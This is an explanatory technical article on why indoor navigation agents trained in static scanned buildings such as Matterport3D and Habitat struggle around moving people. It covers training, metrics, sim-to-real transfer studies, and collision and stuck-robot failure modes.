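# Why navigation agents trained in empty 3D scans fail around moving people

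## How navigation agents are trained in scanned buildings

A navigation policy is a learned function that takes what a robot sees, together with a goal, and returns the robot's next movement. Researchers train many such policies in simulation because real robots are slow, break, and need supervision. For indoor robots, the usual simulated world is a static scan, a 3D reconstruction of a real building, captured once, in which nothing moves. Unlike the scan, the place where the robot will eventually work is physical and has people walking around in it. When a robot fails, these two differences are easy to confuse.

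### From a building to a simulator

Much of the research on robots that follow instructions uses Matterport3D, a collection of 90 scanned buildings released in 2017. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception* (2019) describes how the scans were made. A camera takes panoramas that record colour and depth (RGB-D images) from a series of spots. Software aligns the resulting clouds of 3D points and fits a surface, called a mesh, to them. Annotators then label about 50,000 objects on the mesh, using 40 categories. *Dynamical Audio-Visual Navigation* (2022) reports a total of 10,800 panoramas made from 194,400 images, an average of 120 panoramas per building.

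Before an agent can train in a mesh, a simulator has to draw the image a camera would record from any given position, test whether a position is free or inside a wall, and compute the shortest walkable path between two points. Most current work uses the Habitat simulator. Researchers use two other collections of scanned buildings, Gibson and HM3D, in much the same way.

Scanned buildings contain no moving people because of how they are captured. The panoramas come from different moments, and the reconstruction merges them into one surface with a fixed shape. Somebody who crossed the room between two shots would appear in one panorama and not in the next, and somebody who sat still throughout would become a fixed object in the scan. In the simulator, only the agent's body and camera move. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that early simulators of this kind had no mobile humans.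 Adding them takes separate work on body models and animation.

### Three tasks

The simplest task is to reach a coordinate, such as a point eight metres ahead and three to the left. The policy needs to find free space and track its own position, but it needs no language. A harder task is to find an object, such as a chair, somewhere in the building. The policy must recognise the object, and it does better if it has learned where such objects usually are. *Enhancing Vision-Language Navigation with Multimodal Event Knowledge from Real-World Indoor Tour Videos* (2026) uses the REVERIE benchmark, which lies between object finding and instruction following. REVERIE pairs 4,140 target objects with short instructions that average 18 tokens (words or pieces of words).

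Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of following a written route instruction using camera images. Its standard dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), pairs written directions with routes through the Matterport3D buildings. A typical route leads out of a kitchen, across a small living area and into the bedroom on the left. *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2R instructions average 29 words and use only 990 distinct words. A later dataset, RxR, has longer routes and instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. R2R matters most here because both Li's group and Dong's extended it to build benchmarks with people in them.

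### One episode, step by step

*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra on R2R routes. The agent starts at a given position in an unfamiliar building, with an instruction and one forward-facing colour image, 512 pixels square. It gets no map, depth data or coordinates. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn left or right by 15 degrees, tilt the camera, or issue STOP.

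When the agent moves forward, the simulator checks whether the new position is free, shifts the camera a quarter of a metre, renders the mesh from there, and makes the new image available. Each turn action rotates the agent 15 degrees, so a 90-degree turn towards a door takes six actions, and the agent can look again after each one. A ten-metre corridor takes forty forward steps. The episode ends when the agent issues STOP or reaches the limit of 500 actions or 40 minutes. It counts as a success if the agent has stopped within 3 m of the goal, measured along the walkable route rather than through walls.

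In this loop, no time passes in the scene between actions and the agent has no action for waiting, but neither gap would be noticed in an empty building. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simulated environment pauses while the model deliberates, so an agent that takes five seconds to choose an action returns to exactly the scene it left. Because STOP ends the episode, the agent can hold its position while something else moves only by turning on the spot or tilting the camera.

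Hitting a wall also does little to hinder the agent, at least on R2R routes. *SC²-WM* (2026) explains that the simulated R2R agent has a radius of 0.10 m and may slide along an obstacle it hits, whereas the RxR agent has a radius of 0.18 m and may not slide. The RxR agent also turns in steps of 30 degrees. A policy that gets through doorways by sliding along the frame can therefore do well on R2R but get stuck on RxR.

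All of this describes the continuous setting, in which the agent moves in small steps through free space. R2R began in the discrete setting, where the agent stands at one of a fixed set of viewpoints, usually sees the full panorama, and jumps to a neighbouring viewpoint in a single action. The jump skips the space between viewpoints, so the agent cannot hit a door frame on the way. The continuous versions, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, convert the original routes into paths that an agent can execute in Habitat; *Verify then Steer* (2026) gives a short account. Scores from the two settings are not comparable, even for the same route and instruction.

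### Imitation and reinforcement

The simulator holds the complete map of the building, so a short program can compute the best next action from any position. This program is the expert, and imitation learning trains the policy to copy it. At each step the policy receives the instruction and the current view and assigns a probability to every available action. Training then lowers a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss:

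L = −Σ y(a) · log p(a | instruction, view)

The sum runs over the actions a, and y(a) is 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for the rest. The loss is 0.22 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.8, but 2.30 if it gave 0.1, which leads to a larger correction.

The labels are correct only because nothing moves, so the shortest path computed from a fixed map stays the shortest for the whole episode. Li and colleagues list this "optimal expert" as one of three simplifying assumptions in vision-and-language navigation, along with static surroundings and panoramic views. They argue that these assumptions often lead researchers to overestimate how well agents will transfer to reality. Their own expert for buildings with people in them had to remove occupied places from the map and plan a new route around them.

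Imitation has a second weakness, unrelated to people. The expert visits only sensible places, so once the policy makes a mistake, it sees the building from positions for which it has no examples, and another mistake becomes more likely. The usual remedy is on-policy training, in which the learner's own movements generate some of the training episodes. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), the imitation-only stage of the agent succeeded in 36.2% of episodes on English RxR-CE routes, 5.0 points below the finished model. The interval on that difference is 0.3 to 8.1 points, so the true gain may be small.

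Reinforcement learning does not need expert labels. The policy acts, the simulator returns a reward, and training makes the actions that earn higher rewards more likely. In the final training stage of *MATCH* (2026), each iteration collects 128 episodes with the current policy and then updates it once using PPO, an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy. The 4,000 iterations used 512,000 episodes and took about 120 hours on four graphics processors. Running that many episodes with a physical robot would be impractical, especially with volunteers walking past it.

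Several recent agents learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In *GroundingVLN*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained vision-language model, trained it to imitate 188,000 annotated examples from 21,000 routes, and then applied reinforcement learning to 16,000 samples. The agent's success rate on R2R-CE was 57.2% without the second stage and 69.9% with it.

The model picks a pixel in the image as its next destination. The core of its reward is the sum of three bell-shaped terms, each highest when an error is zero: the sideways distance from the reference route, the difference in progress along that route, and the distance between the chosen endpoint and the reference endpoint. Pixels on walls or furniture get the minimum reward. Further terms reward the right action and a correct reading of the landmarks. Every spatial term depends only on fixed geometry. No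 term penalises coming close to a person, and none could, because the scans contain no people. Whatever the trained policy does around people must come from its pretrained vision model or from treating them as obstacles.

### What the scores measure

Navigation error (NE) is the distance that remains between the agent and the goal when the episode ends. Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes that end at the goal, which in the continuous VLN benchmarks means stopping within 3 m of it. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also takes account of detours:

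SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. Four invented episodes show how the measures can give different results.

| Episode | Shortest route | Distance travelled | Error at the end | Success | Share of SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m | 9 m | 1 m | yes | 1.0 |
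| B | 10 m | 20 m | 2 m | yes | 0.5 |
| C | 8 m | 14 m | 6 m | no | 0 |
| D | 12 m | 15 m | 1 m | yes | 0.8 |

The mean navigation error is 2.5 m, the success rate is 75%, and SPL is 2.3 divided by 4, or 57.5%. In episode C the agent walked through the goal without stopping. Oracle success rate would count that episode as a success, because it requires only that the agent come within 3 m of the goal at any point.

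SPL penalizes only extra distance. Two agents that reach the goal by routes of equal length get the same score, even if one is slower or brushes along every wall. Human-aware scores add terms for contact with people and closeness to them.

### Seen and unseen, zero-shot and retrained

Benchmarks divide test episodes into a seen split, set in the training buildings, and an unseen split, set in buildings held out from training. A large drop from seen to unseen suggests that the policy has memorised particular houses. Most published comparisons use the unseen validation split, val-unseen, which has 1,839 episodes for R2R-CE and 11,006 for RxR-CE. These episodes take place in far fewer buildings. Cai and colleagues count 11 in the English part of RxR-CE val-unseen. In practice, then, a claim that an agent generalises to unfamiliar buildings rests on tests in about a dozen more buildings from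 the same collection, all static like those used in training.

Results on val-unseen have also become harder to check. The official R2R-CE test server, which kept its goal positions secret, closed in January 2026, and *PoseVLN* (2026) reports that the organisers now recommend val-unseen for comparisons. Developers can score their agents on val-unseen as often as they like, so some tuning to it is hard to rule out.

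An agent can be tested around people either zero-shot, meaning it has never trained with them, or after retraining with them. The zero-shot result predicts how an existing policy would perform if deployed unchanged, while the retrained result indicates whether the same design could learn to do better. The VLN literature also uses "zero-shot" for a general-purpose model that nobody has fine-tuned for navigation. Dai and colleagues use it this way for GPT-6-Astra, but they warn that OpenAI's training data may still have included navigation material.

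### Where the best agents stand in 2026

Agents have improved quickly on empty scans. In *GroundingVLN*, Li and colleagues list a 2021 agent with 36% success on R2R-CE val-unseen. By October 2026, the best specially trained agent in Cai and colleagues' table, Robostral Navigate, had reached 77.4%, with an SPL of 74.2%, using a single forward-facing colour camera. The best trained result on RxR-CE in the same table is 76.5%, by Qwen-RobotNav-8B.

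GPT-6-Astra scores higher still, but the evidence is weaker. Dai and colleagues measured 81.3% on R2R-CE, averaged over three runs, and Cai and colleagues measured 80% after letting the model prepare notes and code from the training buildings. Both results come from 100 episodes, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so a lead of three or four points over Robostral Navigate could be chance. Cai's group also reports 88% with ten times the usual number of actions, but they reran only the failed episodes and kept the earlier successes, so the score could not have gone down.

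The software around the model also seems to matter a good deal. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026), the same model scored 52.0% on 50 of those 100 episodes when it was called directly, without the agent software that maintains a continuous session.

A high average success rate also doesn't mean that the agent is dependable on a given route. Dai and colleagues ran the same 100 tasks six times, three at each of two levels of reasoning effort, in buildings where nothing had moved since the scan. The agent succeeded every time on 62 tasks, failed every time on 8, and had mixed results on 30. Many of the failures ended far from the goal. At the higher level of effort, between 10 and 13 episodes in each run ended at least 5 m away, some after the model had reported its arrival in front of the wrong fireplace or door.

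## What the sim-to-real gap is, and where people enter it

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on a physical robot at the same task. A policy that succeeds in 80% of simulated episodes and 60% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. The comparison is only meaningful if the policy, the measure and the difficulty of the routes are the same in both settings. The gap can also be negative, meaning the robot does better than the simulation, because faults in the scans make some tasks harder in simulation than in the building.

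### What makes up the gap

The most obvious part of the gap is appearance. Scans have blurred textures and occasional holes, so a policy trained on images of them may not recognise the same sofa through a robot's camera. Sensing also differs. Simulated depth readings are usually exact, while a real depth camera misreads mirrors. The simulator can also supply the agent's true position, which a real robot has to estimate.

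Movement and contact differ as well. A command to go forward 0.25 m takes the simulated agent exactly that far, but real wheels slip. When the simulated agent touches a wall, a programmed rule determines what happens. The robot's body also matters because it determines the height of the camera, how narrow a gap the robot can fit through, and whether it can fall over.

The remaining part is whether the scene changes by itself. In a static scan, the next state s′ depends only on the current state s and the agent's action a:

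s′ = f(s, a)

Dong and colleagues define their benchmark so that the next state also depends on what people do, which they treat as partly random. With h for the people's movements, the rule becomes:

s′ = f(s, a, h)

A doorway can now be blocked at one step and clear at the next, although the agent has done nothing.

People affect every part of the gap. They look unlike anything in the scans, their legs are thin targets for a laser scanner near the floor, a low camera captures little of them except those legs, and a collision can injure them. An experimenter can use an empty room to test how well a policy works with real images, sensors, floors and walls, but not how well it works in a scene that changes by itself, because only the robot moves there.

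### Four conditions for one policy

Each symbol in this table stands for the success rate of the same policy.

| | No people | People present |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | S₀ (static scan) | S₁ (scan with simulated people) |
| Physical robot | R₀ (empty real room) | R₁ (real room with people) |

A sim-to-real gap is the difference between the two entries in a column, S₀ − R₀ without people and S₁ − R₁ with them. Adding simulated people to a scan changes the result from S₀ to S₁, both in the top row. The drop, S₀ − S₁, is a shift between two simulations, so measuring it doesn't require a robot.

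Rearranging the four terms shows how the row and the columns are related:

(S₁ − R₁) − (S₀ − R₀) = (R₀ − R₁) − (S₀ − S₁)

Adding people widens the gap by however much more real people lower the policy's success rate than simulated people do. Suppose a hypothetical policy succeeds 80% of the time in the empty simulation, 60% in the simulation with people, and 70% in the empty room. If real people also lower its success rate by 20 points, its success rate among them (R₁) will be 50%, and the gap will stay at 10 points. If they lower it by 45 points, R₁ will be 25% and the gap will grow to 35 points. If they step aside and lower it by only 5 points, R₁ will be 65%, which is higher than the policy's success rate in the simulation with people. All three outcomes fit the same three measurements, so R₁ can't be determined without either measuring it or assuming how closely simulated people resemble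 real ones.

Li and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to bridge the sim-to-real gap by adding moving people to the scans. Their argument that S₁ should forecast R₁ better than S₀ does is reasonable, but only measuring R₁ can confirm it. The benchmark also replaces the full panorama with a 60-degree view, so comparing its scores with ordinary R2R scores mixes the effect of people with the effect of the narrower view. Li's and Dong's groups also ran robots near people. Those trials belong in the lower right of the table, and a later section covers them. The transfer studies below concern the left-hand column.

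### Whether simulation ranks policies correctly

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether the better of two policies in simulation is also the better one on a robot. The robot, a small wheeled research platform called LoCoBot, had to reach a given coordinate. They arranged tall cardboard boxes in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m lab room, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They compared nine policies that differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. Each policy ran three times on each of five routes per layout, both in the room and in simulation. This made 405 real runs, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

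The group summarised the result in a sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here sᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies. A value near 1 means the policies with higher simulated scores also have higher real ones, while a value near 0 means the simulated scores are little help in predicting the real ones. The SRCC doesn't measure the size of the gap, so it would be 1 even if every policy scored exactly 40 points lower on the robot.

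With the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition run entirely in simulation, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and 0.18 for success rate. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Nine of the 36 pairs of policies changed order in SPL between the simulator and the room.

Much of the trouble came from the rule that lets an agent slide along a wall it hits. Habitat counted the distance travelled as the straight line between the start and end of the sliding step, even where that line passed through the wall. An agent could therefore cut a corner and record a shorter path than any physical body could take. Agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to exploit this by pressing into walls. The LoCoBot's bump sensors make it stop on contact, so this behaviour fails completely on the robot. One policy that used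 only a colour camera and was trained with sliding reached an SPL of 0.80 in the replica with sliding on, 0.64 with sliding off, and 0.61 on the robot.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the test settings that gave the highest SRCC, trying sliding on and off and eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error, which raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL and cut the reversals from 9 to 5. Oddly, exact movements predicted the real robot's performance best. The group suspects that its model of movement error didn't match how the LoCoBot actually moved.

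The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the group chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same room for which it reported the correlation. With only nine points, a conventional 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The finding about sliding is better supported, because the mechanism is clear and the effect shows up in individual policies.

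*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) follows this advice, citing the same evidence. It turns sliding off and fails any episode with more than 40 collisions. But the simulated agent in the R2R-CE benchmark may still slide, so part of a high score there may come from movements no robot can make.

### How much performance a robot loses

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) put an instruction-following agent trained on R2R onto a TurtleBot2, a low-cost wheeled robot. They scanned a 325 m² office space and collected 111 written instructions for it, covering 1,334 m of routes. People who followed the instructions in simulation succeeded 93% of the time. The agent was trained in the discrete setting, so it needed a list of neighbouring viewpoints to choose from.

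The group changed one condition after another, which makes it possible to see where the performance went.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulation, images from the scanning camera | 55.9% |
| Simulation, images from the robot's cheaper camera | 49.5% |
| The same, after training with randomly altered colours | 52.0% |
| Robot, with a map and the list of viewpoints | 46.8% |
| Robot, with neither | 22.5% |

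Differences in appearance lowered the success rate by 3.9 points after the colour training. Moving from simulated to real driving lowered it by another 5.2, which Anderson and colleagues attributed to the robot stopping slightly away from the exact viewpoints. Removing the map and the list of viewpoints lowered it by a further 24.3. Without them, a separate model had to propose places to go from a laser scan and camera images, and only 60% of its proposals lay within a metre of a true viewpoint. In one case it sent the robot towards a spiral staircase, and it also missed a passable gap between two bookshelves.

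Most of the loss therefore came from the jump between viewpoints. Agents trained in the continuous setting avoid this problem but have to learn to steer. The robot with the map had a success rate of 46.8%, similar to that of the simulated agent that used the same camera, but the two often took noticeably different routes. Their routes scored 0.44 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

Anderson and colleagues worked in daylight and returned the furniture to its original place before each evaluation. They could not keep the office entirely empty, and they mention that the few people present may have lowered the robot's score because people are extremely rare in Matterport3D images. They treat this as a difference in appearance. The experiment cannot show how much those people contributed to the 5.2 points, or whether any of them got in the robot's way.

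Later work tried to find better stopping points for the robot. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer via 3D Feature Fields for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024), the robot turns a full circle at the start, builds a map of objects and passable floor, and uses the map to choose where to stop next. In two example runs in a lab, a LoCoBot recognises landmarks from its instructions and avoids obstacles. This shows that transfer is possible, but two runs are too few to establish a success rate.

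In the largest of these studies in real homes, results differed greatly between kinds of policy. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three kinds on a Hello Robot Stretch, a light wheeled robot, which had to find objects such as beds and televisions in six homes it had never seen. Each kind of policy attempted the same 60 episodes. An end-to-end policy is a single neural network that turns images into actions. A modular policy builds a floor map with labelled objects, uses a learned component to decide where to search, and uses a conventional planner to drive the robot there. The classical policy uses the same map but heads for the nearest unexplored area.

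| Policy | Simulation | Six real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, strongest in simulation | 77% | not run |
| End-to-end, chosen for the homes | 48% | 23% |

The paper's headline comparison for end-to-end learning, a fall from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, uses two different policies. The policy tested in the real homes fell by 25 points, not 54. That comparison is also imperfect, because the simulated episodes took place in other homes.

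To choose that policy, Gervet and colleagues scanned one of the homes and tested four end-to-end versions in it. Their success rates on the simulated benchmark were 77%, 71%, 61% and 48%. In ten real episodes each, they succeeded 0, 0, 1 and 3 times, reversing the ranking. Ten episodes are too few to trust the exact order, but a policy that succeeds in three quarters of simulated episodes and in none of ten real ones has clearly learned something specific to the simulator. The version that did best in the home used a model trained on real photographs to label objects, and its own training stopped after imitation learning. Adding reinforcement learning raised its success rate in simulation but lowered it in the home.

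The paper also gives an SRCC for each policy, but these values are not comparable with Kadian's because Gervet's group computed them over episodes rather than policies. The group describes the measure as a Pearson correlation, which is undefined when a policy fails every real episode. Two policies did so, but the paper reports 0.20 and 0.30 for them. Those values equal the share of episodes with the same outcome in simulation and in the real world, which seems to be what the group calculated.

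The modular policy did better because its learned search component uses a map instead of the camera image. The map, divided into 5 cm squares, looks much the same whether it came from a scan or a real room, but the images differ a great deal. An object-labelling model trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on such images and 0.10 on real ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A policy can succeed about as often in real homes as in simulation and still fail for different reasons. Five of the modular policy's six failures in real homes came from the depth camera, for instance when a mirror reflection put a second bed on the map. The simulated benchmark assumed perfect depth, so none of its failures had that cause. More than half of the simulated failures came from mislabelled objects, often because the scan had made the object unrecognisable. Mislabelling caused none of the real failures. Developers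 who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on object labelling instead of depth errors.

### Legs, camera height and light

All the robots so far had wheels and moved slowly over flat floors. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested R2R agents in bodies that have weight and can fall. They moved the Matterport3D buildings into a physics simulator, repaired holes in the floors by hand so that legs would not get stuck, and removed all routes with stairs. Existing agents' success rate fell by 34% in relative terms when they moved from Habitat to this simulator.

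That figure compares two simulations, so it does not measure a sim-to-real gap. The same is true of comparing a simulation with and without simulated people. The figure is useful because Wang and colleagues could change the gait, the body or the lighting without changing the building.

| Change | Agent | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant movement to simulated walking | CMA | 21.3% | 13.5% |
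| Humanoid to four-legged robot | CMA | 16.0% | 4.7% |
| Bright to dim light | NaVid, colour images only | 22.4% | 10.0% |
| Bright to dim light | CMA, colour and depth | 18.8% | 17.4% |

CMA is a small network that links the words of an instruction to parts of the image, and NaVid is a video-language model with seven billion parameters. The CMA rows use differently trained versions, so figures are comparable only within a row. When its walking was simulated, the humanoid fell in about a quarter of the episodes. When Wang's group trained CMA on views recorded while the robot was walking, success recovered from 13.5% to 18.8% and the robot fell less often. The four-legged robot did badly mainly because its camera sat about half a metre above the floor, much lower than the one used in training. Training on data from all three of the group's robots, together with the original Habitat data, raised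 its success rate to 23.8%.

The paper's only real-world test is small. A Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, attempted 14 indoor episodes. It succeeded once with CMA as trained in Habitat, and four times after CMA was trained further in the physics simulator. Chance could easily account for a difference of three episodes. The number of episodes in which the robot at some point came close enough to the goal to succeed rose from 2 to 8. This is better evidence of improvement, and it suggests that much of the remaining problem was failing to stop at the right time.

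CMA and NaVid are much weaker than the agents that pass 75% on R2R-CE in 2026, and the 2019 to 2022 studies used even older methods, so these success rates are out of date. A stronger vision model may well cope better with dim light or a low camera. But the physical differences that the experiments isolated remain, and a high score in Habitat doesn't show how a current agent handles a walking person.

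### From an empty room to an occupied one

Suppose a policy does about as well in an empty real room as it did in simulation, so that R₀ is close to S₀. This supports the conclusion that the policy transfers to empty rooms. Concluding that it also transfers to the homes and offices where the robot will work requires R₁ to be close to S₀. For that, one has to assume that R₁ is close to R₀, meaning that people make little difference to the policy's performance.

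That assumption would hold if people were like the obstacles in the test rooms. Kadian's group used tall cardboard boxes because both the laser scanner and the camera could detect them easily. They point out that tables and chairs have only narrow supports at the height of the laser. A standing person has much the same shape at that height. Each real run took about six minutes and had a limit of 200 actions, so each action took almost two seconds or more on average. The boxes didn't move, so a view that old was still correct, but a person walking at an ordinary 1.3 m per second covers over two metres in that time.

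Furniture also tolerates contact. Gervet and colleagues list the collisions in every episode, and an episode could have up to 20 before it failed. The modular policy completed 54 of its 60 episodes, but the robot recorded at least one collision in 48 of them, and 14 in one. If success had also required no collisions, as it does in some human-aware benchmarks, the success rate would have been 10% instead of 90%. That standard would be unfair for a robot brushing past a sofa, but it is closer to the right one for a robot in a hallway with a toddler, and the 90% figure was not meant to measure performance there. Gervet and colleagues also do not report whether anyone was at home during the tests.

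Tests in an empty room can rule out a navigation policy but can't show that it is ready to work around people. A policy that can't find the door in an empty room is unlikely to manage in a crowd. People can see a slow robot coming and usually walk around it, so their presence might have little effect on a policy's performance. This may well be true in a quiet corridor, but it is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence from places with people in them.

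A direct test would run the same policies in all four conditions. Researchers could then compute Kadian's coefficient for the right-hand column by pairing each policy's score among simulated people with its score among real ones. This would be harder than the original experiment, which depended on an exact replica. Cardboard boxes stay in the same place for every policy and can be scanned in about ten minutes, but volunteers never walk exactly the same way twice, and if they react to the robot, their movements also depend on the policy being tested. Experimenters would need many more runs per policy to tell whether one scored higher because it was better or because its encounters were easier.

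## How a policy trained without people fails around them

Only robot trials can measure how much people lower a policy's success rate, but three facts about training in static scans give reasons to expect particular failures.

1. Only the agent's own action changes the scene.
2. The expert never waits or gives way, because the shortest path on a fixed map never requires it.
3. Old observations stay true. A doorway that was clear at step 5 is still clear at step 50.

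Training doesn't reward predicting motion, because the expert's next action depends only on the map, the goal and the agent's position. A policy that could predict where a walking person will be in two seconds would get the same loss as one that couldn't.

Imitation training also discourages caution. Suppose a policy approaches an open doorway, where the expert goes straight through. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to the forward step and the rest to turning to look around, its loss is 0.36, compared with 0.05 if it assigns 0.95 to the forward step. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the higher forward probability at every doorway in the training buildings.

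The argument covers only what training rewards, and a policy may be able to do things that training didn't reward. A policy built on a pretrained vision model may keep some of what that model learned about people, and one that treats people as obstacles may get past slow walkers if it takes new observations often enough. So the argument is useful for deciding where to look for failures, but tests are needed to find out which ones occur.

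Adding people to the scan does not remove all three conditions. Li and colleagues list waiting for people to move as one way an agent should adapt, but their agent has no action for waiting. Their expert plans around people, so an agent that copies it sees many detours but never sees the expert stand still while somebody passes.

### How much time an encounter leaves

In *SONG*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which a robot must reach a coordinate while people walk through photorealistic scenes. The robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s and turns at up to 45 degrees per second. The people walk at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s along fixed paths, whatever the robot does.

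Suppose that a robot with these limits meets a person walking straight towards it at 1.0 m/s from 2 m away. The gap closes at the sum of the two speeds:

t = d / (v_robot + v_person) = 2 / (0.5 + 1.0) ≈ 1.3 s

At 0.5 m/s, a 0.25 m forward step takes half a second. The robot therefore has time for fewer than three steps before it and the person meet, and the size of their bodies shortens that time slightly.

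That isn't enough time for the robot to get out of the way. An agent with the R2R actions has to turn on the spot before it can change direction. A 45-degree turn takes three actions and one second, by which time the person is 1 m away. If the robot then drives diagonally, it has moved only about 0.26 m sideways when the two draw level, and no other turning angle gets it further sideways. A person is roughly half a metre wide at the shoulders and a small robot perhaps 0.3 m wide, so their centres need to be at least 0.4 m apart to avoid a collision. If the person doesn't step aside, the robot would have to start turning when the person was about 2.5 m away.

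The gap shrinks from 2.5 m to 2 m in a third of a second, so any delay in choosing when to turn matters. If the policy needs one second to compute its next action and the robot keeps driving meanwhile, the gap shrinks by 1.5 m. The same delay has no effect in a simulator that pauses while the policy computes.

Prediction helps because it lets the robot start turning earlier. From 4 m away, the robot has 2.7 seconds and needs only a small change of direction. But a policy that reacts only to current positions treats a person at that distance as no more of a hazard than a chair. It doesn't turn until the person is close, when it is too late to avoid them by turning.

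### Collisions at doorways and crossings

Doorways make the problem worse because they hide people. Someone coming out of a side room may become visible only when they are 1 m from the robot. If they walk towards it at the speeds above, the robot has 0.67 seconds before they collide, enough for one full step. A careful human driver would slow down before such a doorway, but the expert approaches it at the same speed it uses on open floor, because nothing ever comes out of a doorway in a static scan.

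Dong and colleagues ran BEVBert, an instruction-following agent trained without people, on the same route with and without people present. The route leads from a bathroom through a pantry and a kitchen to a closet. In the empty building, the agent follows it without trouble. With people present, someone crosses the agent's path at step 37, and it fails to adjust and hits them. The group chose this single episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They also report that agents that ignore human movement often fail where several people converge, particularly at tight junctions and doorways.

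In another of their examples, an agent's instruction includes a warning that a child might be running through the hallway. At step 39, the agent collides with a person coming straight at it. The warning evidently wasn't enough to change how the agent moved.

People who cross from the side pose a problem of their own, because a robot's camera may never record them. When two bodies moving at constant speeds are going to collide, the direction from one to the other stays the same while the distance shrinks. For a person crossing the robot's path at a right angle, the angle between the robot's heading and the person is:

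θ = arctan(v_person / v_robot) = arctan(1.0 / 0.5) ≈ 63°

The agents in Li's benchmark have a 60-degree view, which covers 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. A person approaching from 63 degrees to one side stays out of view until the two are almost touching. Until then, every image shows a clear path, so the policy keeps the agent moving, as it learned to do in empty scans.

A wider view removes that blind spot, but it doesn't prevent every collision. BEVBert receives a full panorama in Dong's benchmark, so a narrow camera can't explain its collision. A policy that considers only current positions will tend to choose the wrong side of a moving person. If somebody walks from left to right, the floor ahead of them is free now, but they are about to step onto it. It is safer to pass behind them by steering towards the spot they currently occupy, which in a static scan would stay blocked.

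The collisions were observed, but the explanation that the agent cut in front of the person because it steered for a temporary gap is an inference from the training setup. A recorded path doesn't show why the network produced it.

### Staying stuck after contact

Huang's group tested four existing navigation policies in SONG and found that they typically remained stuck after a collision instead of backing out or choosing another way. This happened even though the simulator returned the robot to its last safe position after each contact. If the robot had not moved for ten steps, the simulator also turned it towards the most open direction in view.

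Huang and colleagues blame the training data. Three of the four policies learned by imitating expert routes, and a perfect expert never bumps into anything, so its routes contain no examples of recovering from a bump. A robot gets stuck when the policy receives an image and chooses to move forward, but the movement fails and the simulator returns the robot to where it was. The policy then receives almost the same image, so it chooses forward again. A policy with memory could detect that the last action had no effect, but it has to learn what that means from examples.

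On-policy training supplies some of those examples, but fewer on R2R routes than one might expect, because the agent is allowed to slide along walls, which corrects many bad approaches, and has no action for moving backwards.

Most of this evidence probably concerns walls and furniture. In SONG, the robot can touch obstacles up to four times and still succeed, but a single contact with a person rules out success. The loop could end sooner with a person, who may walk on after a second and clear the way, but until then a physical robot that keeps choosing "forward" is pushing against the person's legs.

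### Stale maps and lost routes

Two further failures follow from the training setup, but the evidence for both is indirect. The first involves the floor map that many policies and planners build from successive depth images, marking each small square as free or occupied. A common method is to keep a running score for each square. In an illustrative version, the score rises by 0.85 whenever the square looks occupied and falls by 0.4 whenever it looks free, and the planner treats any square with a positive score as blocked.

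Suppose a person stands in a doorway for ten images and then leaves. The score has reached 8.5, so the robot needs 22 images of the empty doorway before the map shows it as open. If the robot has already turned away to look for another route, it won't collect those images, and the doorway stays closed on its map for the rest of the episode. Someone who walks slowly down a corridor can leave a trail of occupied squares that the planner treats as a wall.

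A cap on the score makes the map recover faster, but if the map drops people as soon as they leave the camera's view, the planner treats the floor beside the robot as empty while somebody is still walking there. Neither setting causes trouble in a static scan, because an occupied square stays occupied, so developers who tune a map in static scans can't tell that they chose badly.

A single false entry in its map can mislead a robot, as the mirrored bed did in Gervet's trials. People may cause the same kind of false entry, but this is an inference. Dong's benchmark would not reveal it, because it scores only collisions, distance from the goal and success. If a robot failed because its map showed a wall that no longer exists, the benchmark would record only that it missed its goal.

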